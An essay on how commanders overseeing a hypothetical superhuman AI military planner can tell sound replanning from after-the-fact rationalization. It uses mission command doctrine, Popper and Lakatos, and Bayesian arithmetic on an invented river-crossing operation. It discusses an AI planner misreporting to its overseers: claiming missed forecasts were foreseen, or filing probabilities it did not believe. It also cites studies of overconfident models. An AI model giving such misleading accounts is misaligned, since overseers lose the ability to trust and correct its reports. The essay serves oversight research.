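# Telling Adaptation from Rationalization When a Superhuman Military Plan Departs from Its Forecast

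## Plans, forecasts and what a departure can mean

A military plan sets out how a force will achieve some purpose against an enemy. It also rests on a forecast of which ground the force will hold by which day, how the enemy will respond, and how likely the plan is to work. Once fighting starts, events depart from the forecast. Good plans change too, so a departure alone is not a sign of failure. Commanders have always had to judge whether a changing plan was adapting to the war or failing, and they depended on the people who drew up the plan for much of what they knew.

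The judgment gets harder if an AI system, the *planner*, draws up the plan and revises it as the fighting goes on. The *overseer* is the commander, staff or official who may approve, question or stop the plan. A *superhuman plan* comes from a planner that plans better than people do and whose reasoning people cannot fully check. When such a plan misses its dates, the planner can describe the miss as adaptation or as part of the original design, and that may well be true. But an overseer who could not follow the reasoning behind the plan will not be able to follow the reasoning behind this explanation either, and needs another way to decide whether to believe it.

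Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff for thirty years, wrote in "On Strategy" (1871) that a plan of operations does not reach "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force" (Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell's translation, excerpted on the quotation site WIST). The German for "with any certainty" is *mit einiger Sicherheit*, "with some certainty." Moltke explains just before this that a battle, won or lost, changes the situation so much that no "human acumen" can see past it, and new strategic decisions have to start from the result. The popular version of his remark, "No plan survives contact with the enemy," is the best-known statement about plans and their departures, but it makes a broader claim than he did.

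If no plan survives contact with the enemy, the failure of any particular plan is uninformative, and a planner could cite the slogan every time. Moltke's sentence is about how confidence falls the further ahead a plan reaches, so one can still ask how confident a planner was, about what, and for which date. He mentions human acumen, but he had no reason to ask whether the limit lies in the human mind or in war itself, where the enemy chooses and luck intervenes. If it lies in the human mind, a superhuman planner should be able to predict events beyond the first battle, and missing its early dates counts against it more than it would against a general. A better mind would not remove a limit that lies in war itself. Probably both explanations are partly true, and such a planner could forecast further ahead than Moltke could, but not to the end of a war.

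Moltke returned to the point in a letter of January 1890, which the British writer Spenser Wilkinson printed in the preface to *The Brain of an Army*. He wrote that success in battle, like failure, leads to operations nobody originally intended. So a departure need not be a setback, since a force that breaks through a week early has left its plan just as one that stalls has. He added that the statesman's demands will grow or shrink with the fighting, and that only the supreme authority can balance military and diplomatic considerations. This implies that the purpose of a war can change, but that the staff has no authority to change it.

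The Prussian headquarters also had a planner and an overseer. Moltke drafted the orders but had no authority of his own, so he sent them out in the name of the king, who by Wilkinson's account accepted every draft. Lord Roberts, a British general whose letter Wilkinson also printed, doubted that this proved much. He observed that the orders had been uniformly judicious and that one serious reverse might have made the result very different. Moltke also credited the king with an uncommonly clear eye for the changing situation. The king could therefore form his own view of what Moltke told him, which the overseer of a superhuman plan could not do.

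### What AI planning tools do now

AI tools have begun to do part of a military staff's work. In the fall of 2025, the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH 3 at its Shadow Operations Center-Nellis site in Las Vegas. Six companies and one in-house team brought AI tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. Each called for "courses of action," sequences of steps meant to carry out the *commander's intent*, the short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Deb Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the Air Force's own figures, in which the AI tools needed less than a minute and 97 percent of the best tool's options counted as viable and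 tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiment, gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company whose tool scored 97 percent had normalized all the data beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages. The human participants got the same briefing of about 20 pages, but they were deliberately put under stress and given problems outside their normal training. One of them was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. His team counts 13 steps in producing an executable plan, and generating options is only one of them.

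The data preparation matters because a headquarters in the field would not have a vendor tidying its files before each problem. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the main obstacle to AI planning aids in the cases it examined was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the previous experiment of the series, the AI produced options about 400 times faster than the humans did, but not all of the AI's options were workable, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

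Even at face value, the 97 percent figure rates only the plans a tool proposes. War on the Rocks, in a 2026 article on AI in military headquarters, defines "viable" roughly as able to work given limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. A tool can score very well on that measure and still attach inaccurate probabilities to its plans, revise them badly on the tenth day, or give a misleading account of why it revised them. The article also warns that increasingly coherent output can hide a weak assumption, and that an officer reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed has a different task from one who built it.

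The Pentagon moved from experiments to a standing system in June 2026, when it launched Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It is less clear how well anyone can supervise such agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defense intelligence security official with no direct part in the program called tracking every agent's performance across the department a major challenge.

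A superhuman campaign planner is still hypothetical. Such a machine would plan a month of fighting better than a good staff can, using reasoning the staff cannot follow.

Hill and Blair (2025), writing from inside the US Army, argue in *Alien Oracles* that advanced AI will come to form strategic judgments far beyond human ability in some domains, and that the more creative a judgment is, the less a commander will understand it at the time. They reason partly from games. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that Go masters first dismissed as a mistake. That move, the 37th of the game, proved correct and pivotal. Hill and Blair compare it to the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Ulysses Grant left his supply lines behind. William Tecumseh Sherman predicted disaster, but Grant took the city.

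Both stories give overseers a reason to distrust their own sense of what a blunder looks like, but a weaker reason to trust a planner whose plan has gone off course. People remember Move 37 because it worked, while moves that looked like mistakes and were mistakes are forgotten. In both cases, the choice itself surprised onlookers because they would have chosen differently. A planner that forecasts the capture of a bridge by a certain day and fails to capture it has missed its own prediction, and the limits of human intuition don't explain that miss.

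### An invented operation

An invented operation, with invented figures, illustrates the ambiguity. A force has to reopen a supply route within 30 days. The planner, which is assumed to be superhuman, gives its plan a 0.80 chance of success. It also forecasts two *checkpoints*, which are observable events with stated dates: the force will hold a certain bridge by day 6, and the enemy's reserve will be moving east, away from the route, by day 10. For each checkpoint, the planner gives the probability of the event if the plan is going to succeed and the probability if it is going to fail. The checkpoint's overall probability is the average of these two, weighted by the plan's chances of success and failure.

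| Checkpoint in the invented operation | If the plan will succeed | If the plan will fail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force holds the bridge by day 6 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Enemy reserve moving east by day 10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The two checkpoints are independent given the final outcome. Someone who already knew whether the route would open would learn nothing more about the reserve from news of the bridge. Real checkpoints are seldom independent in this way, because whatever causes a force to lose its bridge may also lead the enemy to keep the reserve where it is.

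"The plan" can mean any of four things. The *purpose* here is an open supply route by day 30. The plan proper is the set of orders and its *branches*, which are courses of action the planner wrote in advance for use if a stated event occurs, such as crossing upstream if the bridge stays in enemy hands. The *expected path* is the sequence of events the planner thinks most likely, here the bridge, then the reserve, then the open route. *Forecasts* are dated predictions, each with a probability, of what will happen if the force follows the plan.

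The distinction between a plan's branches and its expected path has some support in classic military theory. Terence Holmes's *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War* argues that Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist usually read as stressing the chaos of battle, thought a plan must try to predict the enemy's responses and build them in. Such a plan covers many paths, though the force will take only one. If the bridge holds out and the written plan already includes the upstream crossing, the force has missed a forecast and left the expected path but is still following the plan. A force can also meet every checkpoint on time, as forecast, and still fail in its purpose, if it finds on day 30 that the enemy has made the route useless by mining the far end.

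Departures from the expected path are also fairly common. By the planner's own numbers, the invented operation has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one checkpoint. An overseer who halted the force at the first miss would often halt a plan that was going to work.

### Replanning and rationalization

In the invented operation, the force misses both checkpoints. On day 6 the enemy still holds the bridge, and on day 10 the reserve has not moved. The planner issues new orders and reports that it had foreseen both misses.

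*Replanning* means changing the course of action because new information has changed what best serves the purpose. *Rationalization* means redescribing the plan after an outcome so that the outcome appears intended or foreseen. A planner can do both at once, because replanning changes the orders and rationalization changes the account of them. Suppose the planner moves a crossing upstream because the defenders of the bridge turned out to be twice as strong as anyone thought. The change is sound, even if the planner then falsely reports that the upstream crossing was the main effort all along. Or suppose it reports candidly that it did not expect to lose the bridge and does not know why it did, and then sends the force into a worse position. An overseer who judged the new orders by the candor of the report would misjudge them in both cases.

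The overseer needs to assess both the new orders and the planner's explanation for them, but for different decisions. Whether to let the orders stand depends on their merits, and a false explanation does not make them bad. How much to rely on the planner's next report depends on whether the explanation is true. With a human staff these questions tend to merge, because a commander can question the officer and follow the answer. A planner whose reasoning nobody can follow may give a false explanation without intending to deceive. Hill and Blair warn that an AI system may supply a plausible, comforting explanation after the fact that bears little resemblance to the computation behind the decision. They argue this from the nature of such systems and offer no experiment, so other evidence is needed to establish how often it happens.

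Waiting until day 30 would be of limited help, because a plan with a 0.80 chance of success fails one time in five even when the planner has everything right. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph on AI in command systems, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026) notes more generally that a failed plan may have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. People can therefore still dispute whether a plan was sound after the fighting ends. During the operation, the overseer has even less evidence, with only two misses, a set of new orders and the planner's claim that it foresaw them.

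Saying that the planner "foresaw" the misses could mean several things. In the weakest sense it is true but uninformative, since the planner gave the bridge a 0.10 chance of staying in enemy hands and the reserve a 0.30 chance of staying put, and any forecast short of certainty allows for a miss in this way. It could also mean that the plan on file since before day 1 contains a branch for exactly this situation, which the overseer can look up. Or it could mean that the planner expected both misses from the start and showed the overseer a different path from the one it had in mind. This last reading makes the planner look cleverest, but it should worry the overseer most, because it implies that the overseer approved the operation on probabilities, 0.90 for taking the bridge and 0.70 for the reserve moving, that the planner did not believe when it gave them.

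## Judging a change by the commander's intent

An overseer may not need to determine what the planner foresaw. When a human officer departs from a plan, a good superior asks whether the change served the operation's purpose and cares much less whether events matched the forecast. On one view, overseers should judge an AI planner's changes the same way.

The underlying approach is *mission command*, in which commanders state what a force has to achieve and let subordinates decide how. The U.S. Army's doctrine on this, *Mission Command* (2019), gives subordinates that freedom because those on the spot often understand the battle better than headquarters does.

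### What doctrine asks of a subordinate

Of the Army's seven principles of mission command, three must be in place before an operation starts: competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. The commander then supplies an intent and *mission orders*, which state the result to achieve but not the method. Subordinates respond with disciplined initiative, and everyone accepts some risk. Accepting risk differs from gambling, which the Army defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. By that definition, an overseer who approves the invented operation because the planner gives it a 0.80 chance is gambling unless that number is reliable.

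An intent statement is at most a brief paragraph. Commanders write it themselves, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. It may have three parts. The purpose connects the operation to what the higher commander is trying to do. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must accomplish, such as controlling a piece of terrain. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants for the force, the enemy, the ground and the civilians on it when the operation is over.

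The Army treats disciplined initiative as a duty to act within that intent when the orders no longer fit. Subordinates follow the plan until they realize it no longer suits the situation, perhaps because the enemy did something unforeseen or a better opportunity opened up. They must then weigh whether changing it would further the higher commander's intent, and whether that is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. They tell the commander before acting if there is time, and otherwise act and report when they can. The Army's 1941 field regulations made inaction subject to harsher censure than an error of judgment.

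The doctrine's example is the American parachute assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered about 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. They were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the landings from the sea. Instead, small groups attacked whatever enemy they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks, and some German reports overestimated their numbers tenfold. The drop achieved much of what its planners wanted, even though almost nothing went as forecast. An overseer who had checked only whether each unit was at its drop zone would have judged the operation a failure by morning.

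The Army picked that story because it ended well, but other scattered units have lost. Everyone in the story could also tell that the wind had blown the men off course, so nobody had to take a planner's word for it.

### Three questions for a changed plan

Army doctrine implies three questions for judging a subordinate's departure from orders, though it doesn't set them out as a formal test. Did the facts change? Does the new course serve the purpose within the limits the superior gave? Did the subordinate tell the superior as soon as possible?

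These questions suit a superhuman planner because the overseer can understand the purpose, which humans set, even though they may be unable to follow the planner's reasoning. Judging by purpose also avoids rewarding a planner for meeting its dates regardless of the consequences. A planner judged only by its checkpoints might keep attacking the bridge when there was an easier way across. Writing the purpose down before day 1 also blocks one kind of rationalization, because the planner can't later claim that the operation was meant to achieve something else.

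When the planner in the invented operation moves the crossing upstream because the bridge's defenders proved stronger than expected, reconnaissance can confirm their strength without the planner's help. But it may not show whether the enemy reinforced the bridge after day 1 or the planner had miscounted the defenders. Doctrine allows the change in either case, since an officer may also depart from a plan that turns out to have been wrong all along. The overseer should still want to know which happened, because only a miscount would be evidence that the planner's estimates are unreliable.

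The Army also gives subordinates more or less freedom depending on the task. It lists river crossings among the operations that may need tighter central control, because many units have to act together in a short time. So an overseer who generally lets the planner adapt would still have good doctrinal grounds for requiring approval before the upstream crossing.

Reporting should be easier for a machine than for an officer under fire. Unless the enemy cuts its communications, a planner can describe a change within seconds, so there is little excuse for explaining the change only after it has gone wrong. The bigger problem is volume, because a planner that revised its orders every hour would send 720 notices in 30 days, and few overseers would read them all carefully. A more workable rule would require the planner to report any change to a key task beforehand and only log smaller ones.

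*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) argues that once AI can match people at every cognitive task, any military that keeps humans approving or even supervising its decisions will lose. If so, an intent written beforehand would be most of the control people had left. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance from the service's vice chief of staff, also expects less time to decide but still calls war "a human contest of wills." Lacey's claim is chiefly about the decisive opening engagements, though, and an operation that lasts a month also includes slower decisions. Moving a river crossing, unlike redirecting a missile battery under attack, can probably wait an hour for a person to approve it.

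### Commanding AI agents as subordinates

Mission command requires a subordinate, and it isn't obvious that software can be one. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that the US military should treat AI agents as subordinates rather than tools. Nichols, who has led military cyber missions, wants to place agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that the unit controls. Commanders would learn what their agents can do, give them an intent suited to those abilities, and build trust by watching how they perform when cut off. Under this scheme the human commander owns every risk, because an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable for a position it is ordered into.

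The evidence comes from a project that Nichols has run since 2023 and calls a hobby. In his Maryland basement, six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis run dozens of agents. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers hoard it, and they keep working within his intent when he can't be reached. He says he failed at first to get agents to take in an intent, but refined his approach and eventually learned how.

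That experience is useful, but buying graphics cards is an easy case. A bad purchase costs a little money, the buyer can soon check the price against the market, and no enemy is trying to deceive the agents. Nichols also says he trusts his agents because he understands their behavior well enough to bound the risk with guardrails, limits on their tools and kill switches. An overseer could put the same limits and kill switches on a superhuman planner, but would find it much harder to understand its behavior that well, since a campaign planner might face a given kind of enemy only once.

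He points out a difficulty with his proposal to qualify agents on tasks. He treats the task results published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as a qualification record, and finds them uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A planner could likewise excel at maneuver but misread a plain sentence about which town to spare. Qualification would therefore have to test separately whether a planner understands the commander's intent.

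Army Cyber Command has begun something similar on real networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, on an effort that started in April with a few roles, such as data engineers. The command watches how the agents perform, retrains them as needed and gradually decides which tasks they can do alone. For now a human stays in the loop on all the work, and every team of agents checks in daily with a human team. This is probably the most practical way to give an agent more freedom gradually. It works because people can check the agents' output, a check they would lose with a superhuman plan.

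### Whether a machine can read an intent

*Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, an Australian Army Research Centre article that predates current language models, sets three requirements for a machine that takes part in mission command. The machine must interpret a superior's intent, state its own intent to others, and do both quickly enough to keep up with the fighting. The article treats human language as a serious obstacle and suggests the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, as a benchmark. Language models have since removed most of that obstacle. They can restate an order, spot an ambiguity in it and draft supporting orders in seconds.

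Even an accurate restatement of the commander's intent leaves out whatever the commander didn't write down. An officer told to open a supply route knows without asking that the general doesn't want to lose half a brigade doing it. Much of that knowledge comes from going through the same schools and exercises. The Army also counts shared hardship and danger as sources of trust, but an AI planner faces no danger. The article from the Australian center considers trust the harder problem for AI and calls for an appropriate level of it, which can mean lowering trust as well as raising it.

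Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, offer a partial substitute for the shared schooling. They think a soldier could give a machine an objective, an expanded purpose, limitations and preferences if both had common reference points. To create these, they propose that the Army record how its people make decisions in training and keep the results as a "living inventory" that humans and machines can both use. The machine could also send back an estimate of whether the available means match the ends. They report no trial of this proposal.

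An overseer could try a small version before a single operation by having the staff put fifty invented situations to the planner and compare its choices with the commander's. If the planner would shell a hospital to save a day, the commander would know that the statement of intent needs to rule that out. The exercise would work less well for questions of military skill. If the planner chose a different crossing from the commander's, it might have misread the intent or judged the situation better than the commander did, and the comparison alone couldn't show which.

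Another safeguard could be to make the planner restate its intent, before day 1, in terms that events could contradict. Sherman did something similar in April 1864. Grant had told him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, push as far as he could into enemy country and do all possible damage to its war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. In his reply six days later, Sherman committed to keeping Johnston too busy to send any troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant could check that commitment. If troops from Johnston's army had turned up in front of him, Sherman would have failed to keep it, whatever damage he reported in Georgia.

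Trust between human officers is imperfect too. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, conceded that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere." War Room, the Army War College's online journal, attributed difficulties in applying it on home bases to a lack of trust and a bureaucratic aversion to risk. So a machine planner only has to match the uneven understanding that armies already work with. But armies are much less used to the ways a machine might misunderstand an officer than to the ways officers misunderstand each other.

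### Intents that forbid too little or too much

An intent that is too broad can be useless for judging a change, even if it is perfectly understood. For the invented operation, a broad version might read, "Weaken the enemy's hold on the river district." A narrow version might be, "Take the bridge and open the supply route across it by day 30." A third version states the purpose and sets limits: "Reopen the supply route so that the forward brigade can hold its position. By day 30, convoys must be able to run the route's full length every day. Total casualties from day 1 must not exceed 400."

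Suppose that by day 10 the force has taken 150 casualties and missed both checkpoints, and the planner could propose any of four new courses of action. The figures are all invented, and within the example they are the planner's own estimates.

| New course on day 10 | Route open | Further casualties | Broad intent | Narrow intent | Intent with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross upstream and clear the route from the north | Day 27 | 200 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
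| Attack the bridge head-on | Day 20 | 600 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Leave the route and attack the enemy reserve | Day 45 | 200 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Stay in place and shell the defenders | Not by any stated date | 50 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broad intent allows every course in the table. Each one weakens the enemy in some way, and a resourceful planner could even defend a retreat as a way of drawing the enemy into ground it can't hold. An overseer who asked whether a change served the intent would always hear yes, and the answer would often be true, but the overseer would learn nothing from it about whether the operation was working.

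The narrow intent has the opposite fault. It allows only the head-on attack and forbids the upstream crossing, which would reopen the route in time and within the casualty limit. The commander meant to keep the planner under control but ended up ordering the option with the heaviest losses. A still narrower intent that included the dates for the bridge and the reserve would have been violated on day 6, and no later course could satisfy it.

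The intent with limits allows only the crossing and leaves the decision about ends to the overseer. Destroying the reserve might be worth more than the route, but that would be a different purpose, and the planner would have to ask for it openly. Army doctrine describes a similar balance when it advises that mission orders be neither so detailed that they stifle initiative nor so general that they give too little direction. Finding that balance takes practice. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that AI erodes commanders' own judgment, which would make that practice harder to get.

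### Limits on cost, time and loss

Defenders of the intent test can therefore reply that the problem is badly written intents. In *Mission Command*, Daniels (2025), an Air Force captain, calls for clear end states and explicit limits on risk. Daniels also wants superiors to check, before they interfere, whether their own orders defined the end state and whether the subordinate knew the limits. If the planner attacked the reserve under the broad intent, much of the blame would belong to whoever wrote that intent. But Daniels treats trust between commanders as the default, and an overseer can't simply assume that a machine is trustworthy.

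The Army has at times put acceptable risk in the commander's separate guidance instead of the intent paragraph. Where the limits appear matters less than whether the planner receives them before the operation and is unable to revise them. They also have to apply to the running total from day 1. If each new plan came with a fresh allowance of 400 casualties, three plans could result in 1,200 without any of them breaking the rule. A limit of this kind sets how much loss the overseer will accept on the way to the objective, while a trigger for changing course determines what the force does next.

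Such limits are very useful because people can count casualties, shells and days without understanding the plan. The limits will sometimes stop a plan that was about to succeed, such as one that would have opened the route at 430 casualties. This is a real drawback, but the planner can request a higher limit, and someone with the authority to risk those lives can decide whether to grant it.

Most of the table, however, still depends on the planner's estimates. The overseer allowed the upstream crossing because the planner estimated that it would open the route by day 27 with 200 more casualties. Judging whether a course serves the purpose requires a forecast, and a planner that no longer understands the battle can keep proposing courses that serve the purpose only by its own estimates. A human commander would check such estimates against experience, but here the planner is supposed to know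 better than the commander.

Suppose the upstream crossing stalls on day 16 because the river has risen. The planner reports this at once and proposes a ford farther north, which would open the route by day 29. On day 22 the enemy blocks the ford, and the planner proposes a night crossing that would open the route on day 30. Both times, the facts have changed, the new course serves the purpose, casualties stay under 400, and the overseer hears about it promptly. The planner passes the test both times, but the route is still closed. By then, a commander whose staff officer had made those three promises would be comparing them with what had happened, even if each change fit the intent.

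## Judging a change by forecasts written beforehand

The planner's three promises were also forecasts, and by day 22 it had given up the first two dates. An overseer who asks only whether each change serves the purpose would not consider that fact. On a rival view, it is the most important thing the overseer knows, because a plan deserves belief only if the planner states beforehand what will happen, in terms that events could contradict, and does the same for every revision.

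### Theories that nothing could contradict

The argument comes from the philosophy of science, where defenders of a theory can also explain away whatever goes wrong. In *Science*, a lecture to fellow philosophers, Karl Popper (1957) traced his version to Vienna in 1919. Some of his friends admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's psychology because they seemed to explain practically anything. Popper once told Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler had never seen the child, but he attributed the case to feelings of inferiority and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience." Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to that experience.

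He also imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove he dared commit a crime and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. If the theory fits whatever anyone does, fitting one more case is no evidence for it. Observation could have contradicted Einstein's theory of gravitation. The theory implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and Arthur Eddington's expedition could have found that they did not.

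Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. He called predicting so vaguely that the prediction can hardly go wrong a soothsayer's trick. "Pressure on the enemy will increase by day 6" would be such a checkpoint. He also wrote that admirers of a theory that has failed a test can always save it by adding an assumption for the purpose or by reinterpreting the theory, but that this lowers its scientific standing.

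A planner that reports on day 10 that it had foreseen both misses may be doing the same thing. The overseer can guard against this before day 1 by asking what the planner would report if the force took the bridge and what it would report if the force didn't. If the planner would report in both cases that all was going as planned, its report on day 6 won't help the overseer judge whether the plan is working.

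Popper's rule is too strict to apply to plans directly. The planner had allowed for a miss at the bridge, so the miss refutes nothing. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar complaint about Popper's account of science in his BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), arguing that scientists don't abandon a theory merely because facts contradict it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, people already knew it could not properly explain the moon's motion.

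When a planet strays from its predicted orbit, Lakatos said, a Newtonian may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on it. Unlike the rescues Popper objected to, this supposition can be tested, because the Newtonian also calculates where the unknown planet must be and an astronomer can look for it there. Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research program, by what its revisions predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives his two conditions for a "progressive" program: each new theory must predict something new and unexpected, and some of those predictions must come true. A program that fails either condition is "degenerating." His example was Marxism, whose defenders explained Berlin in 1953, Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968 only after each event.

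Lakatos held that a theory can have great scientific value even if nobody understands it, because its value depends on the facts that support it. That standard suits a superhuman plan, which people may not understand. He also counted a prediction as new only if neither rival theories nor common opinion had already made it. A planner's forecast of more fighting around the bridge would not count as new, because any lieutenant would predict the same.

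Lakatos's patience is harder to apply to military plans. He would let a young research program run for decades before it produced results, and he saw nothing dishonest in sticking with a degenerating one as long as its record stayed public. Overseers can use his account of what a good revision looks like without adopting his view of when to give up, because persisting with a bad military plan loses soldiers, while persisting with a bad theory mostly loses time.

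### What two misses do to the forecast

Whenever the planner revises a military plan, it must lower its forecast if the news is bad and set new checkpoints that the plan could fail to meet. Probability theory determines how far the forecast should fall.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 0.80 chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if the plan is working divided by its probability if the plan is failing. In the invented operation, the planner itself put the chance of missing the bridge at 0.05 if the plan was going to succeed and 0.30 if it was going to fail. The ratio is one-sixth, so the odds fall to 4 to 6 and the chance of success to 0.40. For the enemy reserve, the figures were 0.20 and 0.70, a ratio of two-sevenths, so the odds fall to 4 to 21 and the chance of success to 0.16.

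| Events in the invented operation | Chance of this beforehand | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Force takes the bridge, reserve moves east | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Force takes the bridge, reserve stays | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Force misses the bridge, reserve moves east | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Force misses the bridge, reserve stays | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is 0.80 apart from rounding. It must equal the original forecast, because a planner that expected the coming news to raise its forecast on average should have raised it already. So if holding the bridge would raise the forecast, losing it must lower the forecast. Because the planner gave itself a 0.90 chance of taking the bridge, success would have raised its forecast only from 0.80 to 0.84, but failure cuts it to 0.40. A 0.90 chance of gaining 0.044 balances a 0.10 chance of losing 0.40.

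Success here means an open route by day 30, whichever crossing the force uses. The original 0.80 therefore already allowed for the planner's skill at changing course, so new orders alone don't cancel the fall in the forecast. The planner could justify keeping its forecast up after a miss only if other news made up for it, such as a report that the enemy had run out of fuel, and it would have to name that news so that someone could check it. It might also argue that the first miss caused the second, because losing the bridge kept the reserve in place. If so, the second miss adds little and the chance of success stays near 0.40. But the planner could have filed that dependence before day 1 too.

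New checkpoints allow a good plan to recover from missed forecasts. Suppose the planner moves the crossing upstream and forecasts that a battalion will be across by day 14, with a probability of 0.90 if the operation will succeed and 0.40 if it will fail. The chance of success rises from 0.16 to 0.30 if the battalion gets across by then and drops to 0.03 if it doesn't. One correct forecast doesn't make up for two misses, but a few more like it would, and the overseer could track the change without understanding why the planner chose that stretch of river.

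Current AI systems don't reliably revise their beliefs by the right amount. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, now old, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. If a model revises rationally, its starting belief doesn't predict the direction of the revision. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, higher starting beliefs went with more upward revisions, so the models tended to become more confident in their initial beliefs. On the forecasting questions, setups with more of this drift were also less accurate.

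In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault in five newer models choosing chemistry and biology experiments. The models overreacted to new results, especially to the first batch. They still did so after the researchers corrected for measurement noise, which can make even a rational system appear to overreact. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since He and colleagues studied models reasoning by themselves, while Akke and colleagues studied models receiving new data. A wartime planner receives new data all day, so overreaction may be the likelier fault and could lead it to abandon a plan still worth following.

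The overseer can avoid both faults by calculating the new figure from the probabilities that the planner filed before day 1. Earlier figures may also be more trustworthy. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for their chance of success after every step of long coding tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that AI agents judging a finished solution gave less accurate probabilities than agents asked before the work began. The studies used coding tasks and mostly older models, but they don't support the idea that a planner in the middle of an operation is the best judge of how it is going.

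### What "this was foreseen" is worth

After the second miss, with the chance of success at 0.16, the planner says that it had foreseen both misses. The statement's value as evidence depends on how often the planner would make it after two such misses if the plan were working, compared with if it were failing. If it would say so equally often in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of success stays at 0.16, even if the statement is true.

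A somewhat more informative statement doesn't help much. If the planner claims foresight 90% of the time when its plan is working and 60% of the time when it is failing, the ratio is 1.5, and the claim raises the chance of success only to 0.22. To bring the chance back to 0.80, the planner would have to be 21 times as likely to make the claim when the plan is working. An overseer would need records of many plans to estimate these frequencies, and if the planner has always described its setbacks as foreseen, the overseer has little reason to expect a ratio far from 1.

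A dated branch is better evidence, because the planner can't file one after the event. But a planner could easily file 5,000 branches, one for every combination of bridges, dates and enemy movements, and then point to whichever one matched what happened. This would only show that the planner had listed the possibility. The branch becomes useful when the planner attaches a probability of success to it.

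### Checking a branch against the whole plan

Suppose the planner had filed a stronger upstream branch than the checkpoint figures allow for, and had given the operation a 0.70 chance of success after losing the bridge. (Filed alongside those figures, which imply 0.40, it would already be a contradiction.) The overall chance is still 0.80, and the chance of taking the bridge is still 0.90. The chance of success with the bridge in hand then has to be about 0.81, because

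0.80 = 0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.70.

The plan makes sense on these figures. Taking the bridge helps, and losing it hurts somewhat.

The force loses the bridge, and the planner now gives the operation a 0.90 chance of success, claiming that it always expected this figure if the bridge was lost. If that is true, then by the same sum the chance of success with the bridge held was only about 0.79. The force would have been better off without the bridge, and the plan should not have committed soldiers to taking it. The overseer can therefore work out by hand that the planner was either wrong before day 1 or is wrong now.

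The overseer needs a recorded forecast for the branch itself for this, because the overall forecast would barely show the change. With 0.81 for the bridge held and 0.90 for the bridge lost, the overall forecast is 0.82 instead of 0.80. Losing the bridge was so unlikely beforehand that the planner could have given that branch almost any number without changing the overall forecast much.

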